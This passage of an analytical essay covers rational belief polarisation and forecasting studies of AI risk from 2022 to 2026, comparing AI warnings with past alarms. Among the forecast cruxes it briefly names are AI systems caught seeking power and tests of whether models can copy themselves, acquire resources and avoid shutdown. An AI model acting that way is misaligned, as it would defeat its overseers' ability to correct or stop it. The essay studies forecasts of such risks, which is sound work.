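Daniel: 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.30

They had the same prior, saw the same event and made no mistake, and they are now 30 points apart.

Why would their probabilities differ? Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, trace such cases to a background question. Two doctors who see the same high cholesterol result can reach opposite diagnoses if they disagree about the patient's blood sugar and blood sugar affects what the result means. For Clara and Daniel, the background question might be why governments borrow. Say they agree on these chances of seeing debt grow without a crisis in a given year:

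| Why governments mostly borrow | If the economy is fragile | If it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| To put off trouble | 70% | 30% |
| To invest | 20% | 80% |

Clara is 80% sure that governments borrow to put off trouble, while Daniel puts the chance at 20%. Averaging the rows with those weights gives the probabilities they started with. The year's news was equally likely on either view of borrowing, so it is no evidence for one over the other.

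If the same news arrives every year, the gap at first gets wider.

| Years of rising debt and no crisis | Clara's belief that the economy is fragile | Daniel's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 67% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 11% |
| 10 | 51% | 6% |
| 20 | 22% | 2% |

*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) similarly finds that Bayesian opinions can drift apart over short runs of evidence and converge over long ones. Clara eventually changes her mind because a sound economy that borrows to invest is the most likely to produce an unbroken run of quiet years. But if the 80% in the first of these tables were 70%, that economy would produce quiet years no more often than a fragile one that borrows to put off trouble. Clara would then settle at about 80% and Daniel at about 20%, and further quiet years would not change their views.

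Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, proved that even a tiny doubt about what signals mean can keep people disagreeing after they see the same evidence. In one of their examples, one person expects good news in about 70% of months if an economy is sound, and another expects it in about 80%. Both allow a very small chance that the news is uninformative. Years later, 70% of months have brought good news. The first person concludes that the economy is sound. The second expected a different figure whether the economy was sound or not, so she decides that the news was uninformative and returns to her prior belief.

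Each was almost certain beforehand that they would learn the truth and the other would not. The result depends on how people treat very unlikely outcomes. Under some common assumptions about those outcomes, such as the bell curve, small doubts do not cause lasting disagreement.

Someone like Chang, who thinks Chinese statistics are invented, can treat a run of good ones as grounds for more suspicion. A comparison by Acemoglu and colleagues makes this seem more reasonable. Traces of nuclear material at three sites suggest a secret weapons programme, but traces in every building in the country suggest a faulty detector.

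Jern and colleagues show that the 1979 students could have been reasoning well, for instance if each thought most experts disagreed with them and that biased researchers find what they expect. They don't claim that the students were. When they generated models of this kind at random, only between 5% and 12% produced beliefs that moved apart, so the argument doesn't excuse such cases in general.

In *Rational Polarization* (2023), Kevin Dorst points to a limit on such models that an observer can use. Like the near-term pessimist in the first section, a standard Bayesian such as Clara can't expect every outcome to make her more confident. She thought the year's news had a 50% chance, and it raised her belief from 50% to 60%, so the other possible outcomes must leave her at 40% on average. A crisis would raise her belief, so something else, perhaps debt that levels off, has to lower it a good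 deal. A commentator who treats rising debt as a sign of weakness and falling debt as a sign of collapse can't use Clara's defence.

Dorst himself thinks people can reasonably break this rule when evidence is ambiguous. His example is a puzzle that asks whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. A solver who finds a word is certain, but one who finds nothing can't tell whether there is no word or she missed it. If half the strings can be completed and she finds the word in half of those, a standard Bayesian would put the chance of a word at 33% after a failed search. That keeps the average belief, across successful and failed searches, at 50%. A solver who doesn't know how much her failure means might reasonably stay at 45%, which raises the average to 59%. Over many puzzles, she will overestimate how many have answers.

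Dorst argues that people are better at finding flaws in studies that contradict their views, so checking those studies is the most useful thing they can do on any one occasion. Over years, this habit moves them steadily away from the other side. Dorst accepts that someone choosing a policy for life would do better to check both sides equally. That is a large concession to those who attribute lasting camps to errors of reasoning, because a camp's habits over decades look more like a policy than a single occasion.

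The theories of reasonable disagreement explain why camps keep their core theses, but they are much less able to explain why members make confident forecasts with dates. Chang, Eslake and Lardy could reasonably disagree about what the same bad loans meant. But no view about statistics or state banks would justify Deffeyes's 99% confidence in his date, or Chang's bet on 2012 after a decade in which the Party had not fallen.

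### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation leads an observer to expect something different, provided that someone collects the right records before the event.

| Explanation | What would support it | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of reasoning | People privately move less than their own earlier answers require | Tetlock's experts |
| Rewards | People concede more in private, or once they have nothing to lose | Ehrlich's remarks to his friend |
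| Selection | Leavers changed their minds and stayers didn't | Monbiot and Hopkins on peak oil |
| Reasonable disagreement | Both sides state different probabilities in advance, then move as far as those require | None |

Tetlock's evidence is the strongest. Because his experts answered anonymously, playing to an audience can't explain why they changed their views too little. Honest differences of interpretation can't either, because he measured the experts against their own earlier answers. But his findings are only averages for the participants, who were experts on many subjects, so they don't show whether Campbell or Rowen was typical.

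In the three disputes, hardly anyone stated in advance how likely the coming events would be if the other side were right. Adelman and Lynch came closest by naming two signs that would count against their view, but they gave no probabilities. Without probabilities, an observer in 2011 couldn't tell a pessimist about China who had reasoned like Clara from one who had ignored ten years of evidence, because both would still have said that the system had to fail.

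The evidence about private belief is also weak. Ehrlich's private admission is second-hand, Chang has never published a probability, and nobody has traced the readers who gave up on peak oil to ask why. We therefore can't tell whether rewards or real conviction kept the famous members in their camps, or how many ordinary members learned something and left.

Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, identify one reason why members of a camp may misjudge how their opponents will respond to evidence. In their experiment, people who disagreed expected new information to move the other person towards their own view. This is reasonable, since anyone who holds a view thinks the evidence will tend to favour it. But each camp will then expect events to change the other's mind, and when that doesn't happen, the explanation that comes most easily to mind is stubbornness.

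## The AI risk dispute, 2022 to 2026

In the disputes over population, oil and China, we have to infer most people's beliefs from what they published. The record on AI is better because researchers began asking members of both camps for probabilities in 2022 and have since asked some of them again.

Both camps expect AI to become very powerful. The concerned (the pessimists) think this will happen within decades, that AI systems may acquire goals that lead to human extinction, and that society will respond too slowly. They point out that when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on most continents, large mammals there went extinct as a result. The sceptics think that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone would be hard even for a very advanced machine, and that society will respond better to the danger than the concerned expect. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts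 and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, sceptics also tend to think the world is more resilient to catastrophe than the concerned do.

A person can come to expect much more capable AI without thinking a catastrophe is more likely, so an observer has to track beliefs about capability and risk separately.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate or biological threats and 80 superforecasters, people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on questions that came due within a year or two. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast well a year or two ahead hold particular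 views about the rest of the century.

Karger described the four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters had to argue with experts. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants also wrote out their reasons, and those whose arguments their teammates voted most useful won cash prizes.

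Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers paid for accuracy on nearer events and for correctly guessing other participants' answers, because nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
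|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids and other natural causes bring extinction | 0.004% | About the same |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The asteroid figures rule out the simple explanation that people who study disasters are gloomier about everything. The two groups agreed where they had a long record of past events to work from, but disagreed about things that had never happened.

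The two groups began even further apart on AI. In the first stage the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. The gap then fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 because the experts halved their estimate to 3%, while the superforecasters moved slightly away from them. The experts' change was bigger than it looks, since going from 6% to 3% takes a likelihood ratio of about a half, which would move someone from 50% to 33%.

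Karger nevertheless called persuasion "largely a wash". The experts may have been responding to news of growing interest in AI safety rather than to the superforecasters' arguments. By the end, they still put the probability of extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially moved the other in four months of discussion.

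They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. But an unbiased person who thinks the danger starts when AI surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The researchers also found that the most worried people overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is harder to explain without bias. People who believe that others nearly agree with them have less reason to reconsider their own views.

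Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, partly blamed the format. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions, while he wanted to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was more of the hype they had heard for decades. His main success was with a man who found it very mysterious how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey told him about the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work, the man began to think the problem solvable. McCluskey did not notice any participants with substantial machine learning expertise, so the experts may not have been well placed to persuade anyone either.

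Both groups were also unusual samples. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they didn't think these risks were real and didn't expect to enjoy the tournament. Some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to take part. If so, the gap between the camps is wider than the tournament measured.

The organisers also put the questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. They then showed them eight or ten rare events with their known probabilities and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest figure that remained, so the original 2% may have meant only "very unlikely". Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had told interviewers that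 she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

When he gave the interview, nobody had tried the same experiment on the experts or the superforecasters. Both groups could handle tiny probabilities when estimating asteroid risk, which suggests the gap on AI isn't only due to how they express small probabilities.

### Eleven against eleven

The institute ran a second study in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides had not converged. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the institute recruited 22 people because they disagreed about the risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the participants read, forecast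 and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant 31.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the concerned group's figure went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 167 times.

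Even this overstates the effect of the arguments. Six of the concerned lowered their figures, and three of those six said they did so because AI risk had begun to draw attention from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Those three were responding to events they would presumably have learned of without the study.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first, which Astral Codex Ten had raised as a criticism of the tournament, was that participants had not engaged properly with each other's arguments. The evidence was moderately against this, since members of each group could summarise the other's case well. A critic could still say that 50 or 100 hours were too few, but Karger saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

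Different expectations for 2030 also explained little of the disagreement between the groups. The researchers had hoped they would explain more, because events would then settle the dispute within a few years. Participants proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and estimated how each answer would change their view of 2100. By their estimates, even the best questions would have closed little of the gap.

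The groups did differ in what they expected over the long run. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. But they gave similar odds that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the concerned at 88%.

The two sides came much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the population or causing very low human wellbeing. The concerned gave this 40% and the sceptics 30%. If the sceptics' 30% came from the same risk every year, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%. So the sceptics resemble the patient pessimist in the first section, who doubted the date more than the danger. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high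 risk".

Finally, there was good evidence that the dispute reflected deeper differences in how people think the world works. The sceptics assumed that change is usually slow. The concerned reasoned from the fate of species that met a more intelligent one, and were more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps. Explaining such an argument more clearly will not persuade a sceptic who discounts arguments of that kind in general. The sceptics said that demonstrations would change their minds.

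One of the most informative questions for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds by 2030. Deferring to people you trust can be sensible, because they may have noticed something you missed. But it can also keep a camp from changing its mind, because each member is waiting for the others to change first.

### What one good question is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues compared how informative each question was with an oracle that tells you whether AI causes an existential catastrophe. For at least half of the people in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as the oracle. They illustrated this with two imaginary people, each with a crux that has a 20% chance of happening.

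| | Risk now | If their crux happens (20%) | If it doesn't (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The numbers obey the rule that a prior equals the average of the beliefs it might turn into:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 1%

A concerned person would change their mind in response to good news, perhaps a breakthrough in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while a sceptic would do so in response to bad news, such as an AI caught seeking power.

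To see why such a question is worth about 5% of an oracle, measure uncertainty by its entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The concerned person starts with a probability of 25%, which is 0.811 bits of uncertainty, measured as entropy. The answer to the question has a 20% chance of lowering that probability to 6.2% and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%, which leaves an average of 0.769 bits. Learning the answer therefore removes 0.042 bits on average, or 5% of the uncertainty that an oracle would remove. The same calculation for the sceptic gives about 9%.

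Good questions for each person don't necessarily bring their views closer together. If each responds only to their own crux and the cruxes are independent, there is a 4% chance that both happen, which would leave the two people less than 3 points apart. But there is a 64% chance that neither happens, and then the gap grows from 24 points to 29, even though both people have learned something and updated correctly.

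The researchers therefore also looked for questions that would narrow the gap. For each pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, they calculated the average gap that would remain between the two people's probabilities after a question was answered, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. They then subtracted that average from the current gap to get the expected narrowing.

Their best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair, learning the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 points to an average of 21.48, or by about 5%.

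An example shows why the number is so small. According to Karger, the sceptics gave this finding about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The concerned person's figures below are invented.

| | Chance of the finding | Risk if METR finds it | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 25% | 31% | 23% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Gap between them | | 30 points | 22.9 points |

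They start 24.9 points apart. If an observer gives the finding a 13% chance, halfway between their estimates, the average gap afterwards is

0.13 × 30 + 0.87 × 22.9 = 23.8 points

which is a narrowing of about 1.1 points, or 4%.

The expected narrowing depends on whose probability of the finding is used. With the sceptic's 1%, the gap shrinks by 1.9 points, nearly all because the concerned person becomes less worried. With the concerned person's 25%, it shrinks by only 0.2 points, because the sceptic becomes more worried. Each expects the other to move, as the people in Agranov and Detkova's experiment did. If they agreed on the chance of the finding, neither could expect it to narrow the gap, because each person's average future belief equals their present one. These groups mostly agreed about the next few years, so questions about those years could do little to bring them together on average.

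Few questions mattered to both sides. The concerned group cared most about progress in aligning AI systems with human intentions, and also thought a long war between major powers would matter a great deal. The sceptics cared about lethal new technologies and harmful behaviour by AI systems. People most often discuss near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI capabilities, but these were weak cruxes, meaning that learning how they turned out would do little to change minds.

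The study's participants wrote down how far particular events should change their beliefs, a record that the older disputes lacked. In 2030 an observer will be able to compare the participants' new beliefs with those earlier answers.

### Revisions in 2023

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published his estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from before and after he learned of the tournament's results. His earlier estimate was 33%. The tournament's figures were 3% and lower, and he could not dismiss the participants as careless or badly motivated. He reasoned that since he wants people who deny the moon landing to defer to experts, he should be willing to do the same.

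He lowered his estimate to 20–25%, a quarter to two-fifths of the way to the experts' 3%, and said he could not make his intuition go lower. McCluskey's account had made him doubt the other side's arguments, which he thought were the same poor ones he had heard elsewhere. He gave two dated figures and the reason for the change, and no such record exists for Ehrlich or Chang. Some readers will still think he checked unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence.

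Alexander changed his view because of other people's opinions. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March gave people new evidence about AI itself, and they drew different conclusions from it. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. The site's users change over time, so the rise doesn't show how many individuals became more worried. The three concerned participants in the second study became less worried after GPT-4 because it had alerted people to the risk. When the institute went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers.

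People can react to the same event in opposite ways without either side making a mistake, as the models of reasonable disagreement in the previous section showed. GPT-4 was evidence that powerful AI would come sooner, but also that governments would pay attention. Whether it made a catastrophe more likely depends on which of these matters more.

Karger said that he too held fairly strong beliefs about these risks and that the tournament he had run had not affected them much.

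### The questions that came due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

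| What happened | Probability from experts | From superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Each ratio shows how much better the experts did on that question. Multiplying all four gives 65, which would make an undecided reader 98% confident that the experts understood AI progress better. That is far too high, because the four results have a common cause. AI improved faster than expected, and a group that underestimated the pace would miss on all four questions. The fair ratio is probably closer to that of a single question, say 4, which would make that reader 80% confident.

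The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. By July 2023, GPT-4 had already cost $63 million to train, according to a leak, and Karger expected both forecasts to prove too low.

However, the experts were not more accurate in general. Clean hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology.

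The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their view of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so good short-run forecasters were about as worried as bad ones. Only some of the 38 questions concerned AI, and accuracy on hydrogen prices may have little to do with judgement about AI. Either way, the first few years of results have not shown whose views about 2100 to trust.

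The superforecasters' estimates show why surprises about capability may leave their view of the risk nearly unchanged. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual ability, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. So even if the Olympiad result had convinced a typical superforecaster that AGI was certain to come by 2070, the right response would have been to raise that estimate by about 0.6 percentage points, which would look to an outsider like refusing to learn.

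The superforecasters had given the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, though, so they could not reasonably leave their view of AI progress unchanged. The tournament's next large set of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### The same panel, nine months apart

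The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the first survey, in summer 2025, panelists estimated how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The panel answered the question again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers.

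| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The comparison includes only people who answered both times, 264 of them experts or superforecasters, so the changes can't come from people joining or leaving. Both groups moved in the same direction, as supporters and opponents of the death penalty did in Guess and Coppock's experiment. But the superforecasters moved about twice as far, which cut the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

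The averages combine forecasts that moved in opposite directions. Among the 264, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, though many of them changed which level they thought most likely. The superforecasters' most common choice rose from level 7, which Silver calls the technology of the decade, in 2025 to level 8, the technology of the century, in 2026.

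The superforecasters also no longer expect advanced AI later than the experts do. In the 2022 tournament, they expected it in 2060 and the experts expected it in 2046. In the 2026 survey, both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. The definitions and the people differed between the two studies, so the dates don't show that the experts pushed their forecast back by four years.

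The panel's forecasts can still lag behind events. Panelists were asked to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the best AI model could complete with 80% success. When the survey began, the figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

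Silver's scale measures the size of AI's effect, not whether that effect is good. Among superforecasters, 69.8% expected AI's overall effect in the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

### Forecasts of harm in June 2026

The panel's next survey, from 19 May to 10 June, covered harm directly. Its main question was about an AI-related catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two possible futures. In 2030, AI is a capable assistant if progress is slow, and matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks if progress is rapid.

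| AI-related catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts' beliefs about AI capability affect their beliefs about risk. One who went from expecting slow progress to expecting rapid progress should multiply their estimate of the risk this century by five. In their written answers, optimists and pessimists gave the same reason, that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

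An expert who is unsure how fast AI will improve should presumably give a figure between 2% and 10%. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12% for the same event by the same year. AI has since improved faster than most of them expected, yet the newer figures are no higher. The experts were different and the questions were not identical, so this doesn't show that anyone became less worried. But it also doesn't support the idea that surprising progress has made experts as a group much more afraid of a catastrophe.

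The panel also forecast a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven disaster of this size by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| The US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% | 50% |

The superforecasters, who supplied most of the sceptics in the 2023 study, thought a disaster of this size slightly more likely than the experts did. The public gave it only a 35% chance. The superforecasters and experts both thought that, if it happened, there was an even chance it would come by 2035. Most expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

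Such a disaster might not bring the camps together. In their written answers, some forecasters expected warning events to make governments impose protections before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. They could see 50 deaths followed by strict new rules as making a catastrophe less likely, while someone who expects governments to fail would see the same deaths as an early sign of worse to come. Governments' response would be more informative than the disaster itself, provided both sides had said beforehand what response they expected.

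On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count this toward the forecast about restrictions, because the question covered only restrictions on a first release and Anthropic had already released both models.

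## What the older disputes imply for AI risk

The forecasting studies have not settled whose view of AI risk deserves more trust, so many commentators point to the record of earlier alarms instead. Their argument has four steps:

1. Past warnings of catastrophe mostly proved false.
2. Warnings about AI resemble them in the ways that matter.
3. A new warning that resembles a group of old ones is about as likely to be right as they were.
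4. People should therefore give warnings about AI little weight.

Several writers made versions of this argument in the autumn of 2026. In September Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) put a warning by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, next to Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve. A week later the political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, listed a century of warnings that he thinks failed. They include the claim after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and Hans Morgenthau's 1979 claim that nuclear war was inevitable.

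Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares warnings about AI with Ehrlich's. He describes how *The Limits to Growth* used a computer simulation called World3 to add charts and numbers to Ehrlich's rough calculations. He thinks people who warn about AI borrow the same "illusory objectivity" when they draw exponential curves of machine intelligence. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that people who work in AI have mostly predicted it wrongly, and that their jobs make them less reliable as commentators.

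### Does AI belong with the old alarms?

The Issues & Insights editorial compared Ehrlich's definite forecast that people would starve with Coxon's statement that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If the decade passes safely, that would weaken Coxon's claim but not prove it wrong, as it would a definite forecast like Ehrlich's. How much it would weaken the claim depends on the probability behind "could", which Coxon did not give.

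Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) similarly compared Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI. Ehrlich had said that the end would come "sometime in the next 15 years". Yudkowsky wrote that if people build a superhumanly smart AI, the most likely result is that everyone dies. He gave no date, and his claim applies only once such an AI exists, so it is harder to test than Ehrlich's forecast, but it also has not failed.

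The older pessimists mostly went wrong by underestimating technology. Ehrlich did not foresee how far new wheat would spread, and Campbell and Laherrère did not foresee the shale boom. By contrast, the people most worried about AI have generally expected technology to advance quickly. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months.

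The lesson that people should not bet against human invention supports the concerned camp on how capable AI will become, but the sceptics on whether people will find ways to control it. The Edgy Optimist, writing about Ehrlich, argues that nobody can rely on people to solve the problems they create, but that any forecast must take account of how often they have done so. Invention could both increase the risk from AI and help people control it, and the record of old alarms cannot show which effect is stronger.

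Calling a camp a cult does not settle the question either. In 2006 the energy scholar Vaclav Smil wrote that the peak oil movement had "all the marks of a catastrophist apocalyptic cult", as he recalled in IEEE Spectrum. He had some reason to, since Richard Duncan, for instance, thought declining oil output would return people to hunting and gathering. But Smil also forecast that very large volumes of oil would stay on the market during the first half of this century, and output went on to set new records. He deserves credit for being right because he made a forecast that could have failed. Critics who call people worried about AI risk a cult should make a similar forecast about AI.

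### Warnings that came true

The first premise depends on which warnings get onto the list. An essay from the Social Science Research Council links fears about AI to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for an apocalypse. Any past prediction of human extinction on such a list must have failed, because otherwise nobody would be alive to compile it. The record would look the same even if humanity had narrowly escaped several times.

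Smaller disasters leave survivors to record them, and some warnings about them were right. The warning in Mueller's first example was half right. The next war came and killed tens of millions of people, but European civilisation survived and armies hardly used the chemical weapons that had caused much of the fear.

Scott Alexander gives a more recent case in his 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. Critics said in 2020 and 2022 that President Joe Biden had dementia, and each time Alexander thought a good public performance had proved them wrong. When they said it again in 2024, he ignored them, and he later decided that this was a mistake. His evidence is his own change of mind, not a diagnosis, but he explains his error well. An old man can still develop dementia after a false alarm. Alexander puts that risk at about 4% a year, so after two years of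 not paying attention there was about an 8% chance that he had missed it.

People may also have prevented some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings. Mueller approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial that argued society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". People restrained nuclear weapons partly because the weapons frightened them. Morgenthau was wrong that nothing could be done, but this history doesn't support ignoring the next warning.

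Optimists have also persisted after failed forecasts. Rowen went on forecasting a freer China, and Yergin kept mocking the pessimists after his own oil price forecast had failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found in August that four of the five prominent AI forecasts it could settle had missed. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The sample is tiny, and the site grades only hits and misses, so a forecast that comes true a year late counts as a miss, just like one that never does. Todd's comparison suggests that many company forecasts were merely early. Persistence after a miss therefore can't show which camp is wrong.

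### The doctor and the drug

Alexander's main reply is an analogy about repeated warnings of a growing danger. A patient wants to try an experimental drug at 100 mg, and his doctor warns that it might not be safe. He takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine each time. He concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that some dose would eventually kill him and that nobody knew which.

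Alexander thinks critics of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, reasoned like the patient. They complained that safety advocates had worried about one size of AI model, then one ten times larger, then one ten times larger again.

He uses an example from the war in Ukraine to show how little credibility such warnings should lose when the predicted disaster doesn't happen. Suppose one theory gives each new Western weapon a 2% chance of provoking Russia into using a nuclear weapon, and a rival theory gives it no chance. Someone who starts out thinking the two theories are equally likely, and then sees three weapons delivered without a nuclear response, should still give the first theory a 48.5% chance of being right.

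But Alexander thinks some false alarms should reduce trust in the person who raises them. He imagines Penny Panic, who announces before each election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. The risk doesn't grow with each election as it does with a rising dose. Three elections without a dictatorship should destroy nearly all of a listener's trust in Penny if she put the chance at 90% each time, but very little of it if she put the chance at 2%.

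Alexander's argument is a good reply to people who count false alarms without asking how confident the people raising them were. It gives less support to those who are concerned about AI. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that the essay assumes what is in dispute, that the danger must come eventually. Every drug is toxic at some dose, but the same may not be true of AI. Alexander writes that it would be surprising if AI could never hack important systems or help terrorists. Many sceptics would accept that, but it doesn't follow that AI will eventually threaten everyone's life. The argument is a good reason to test each new model, though it leaves the probability of extinction open.

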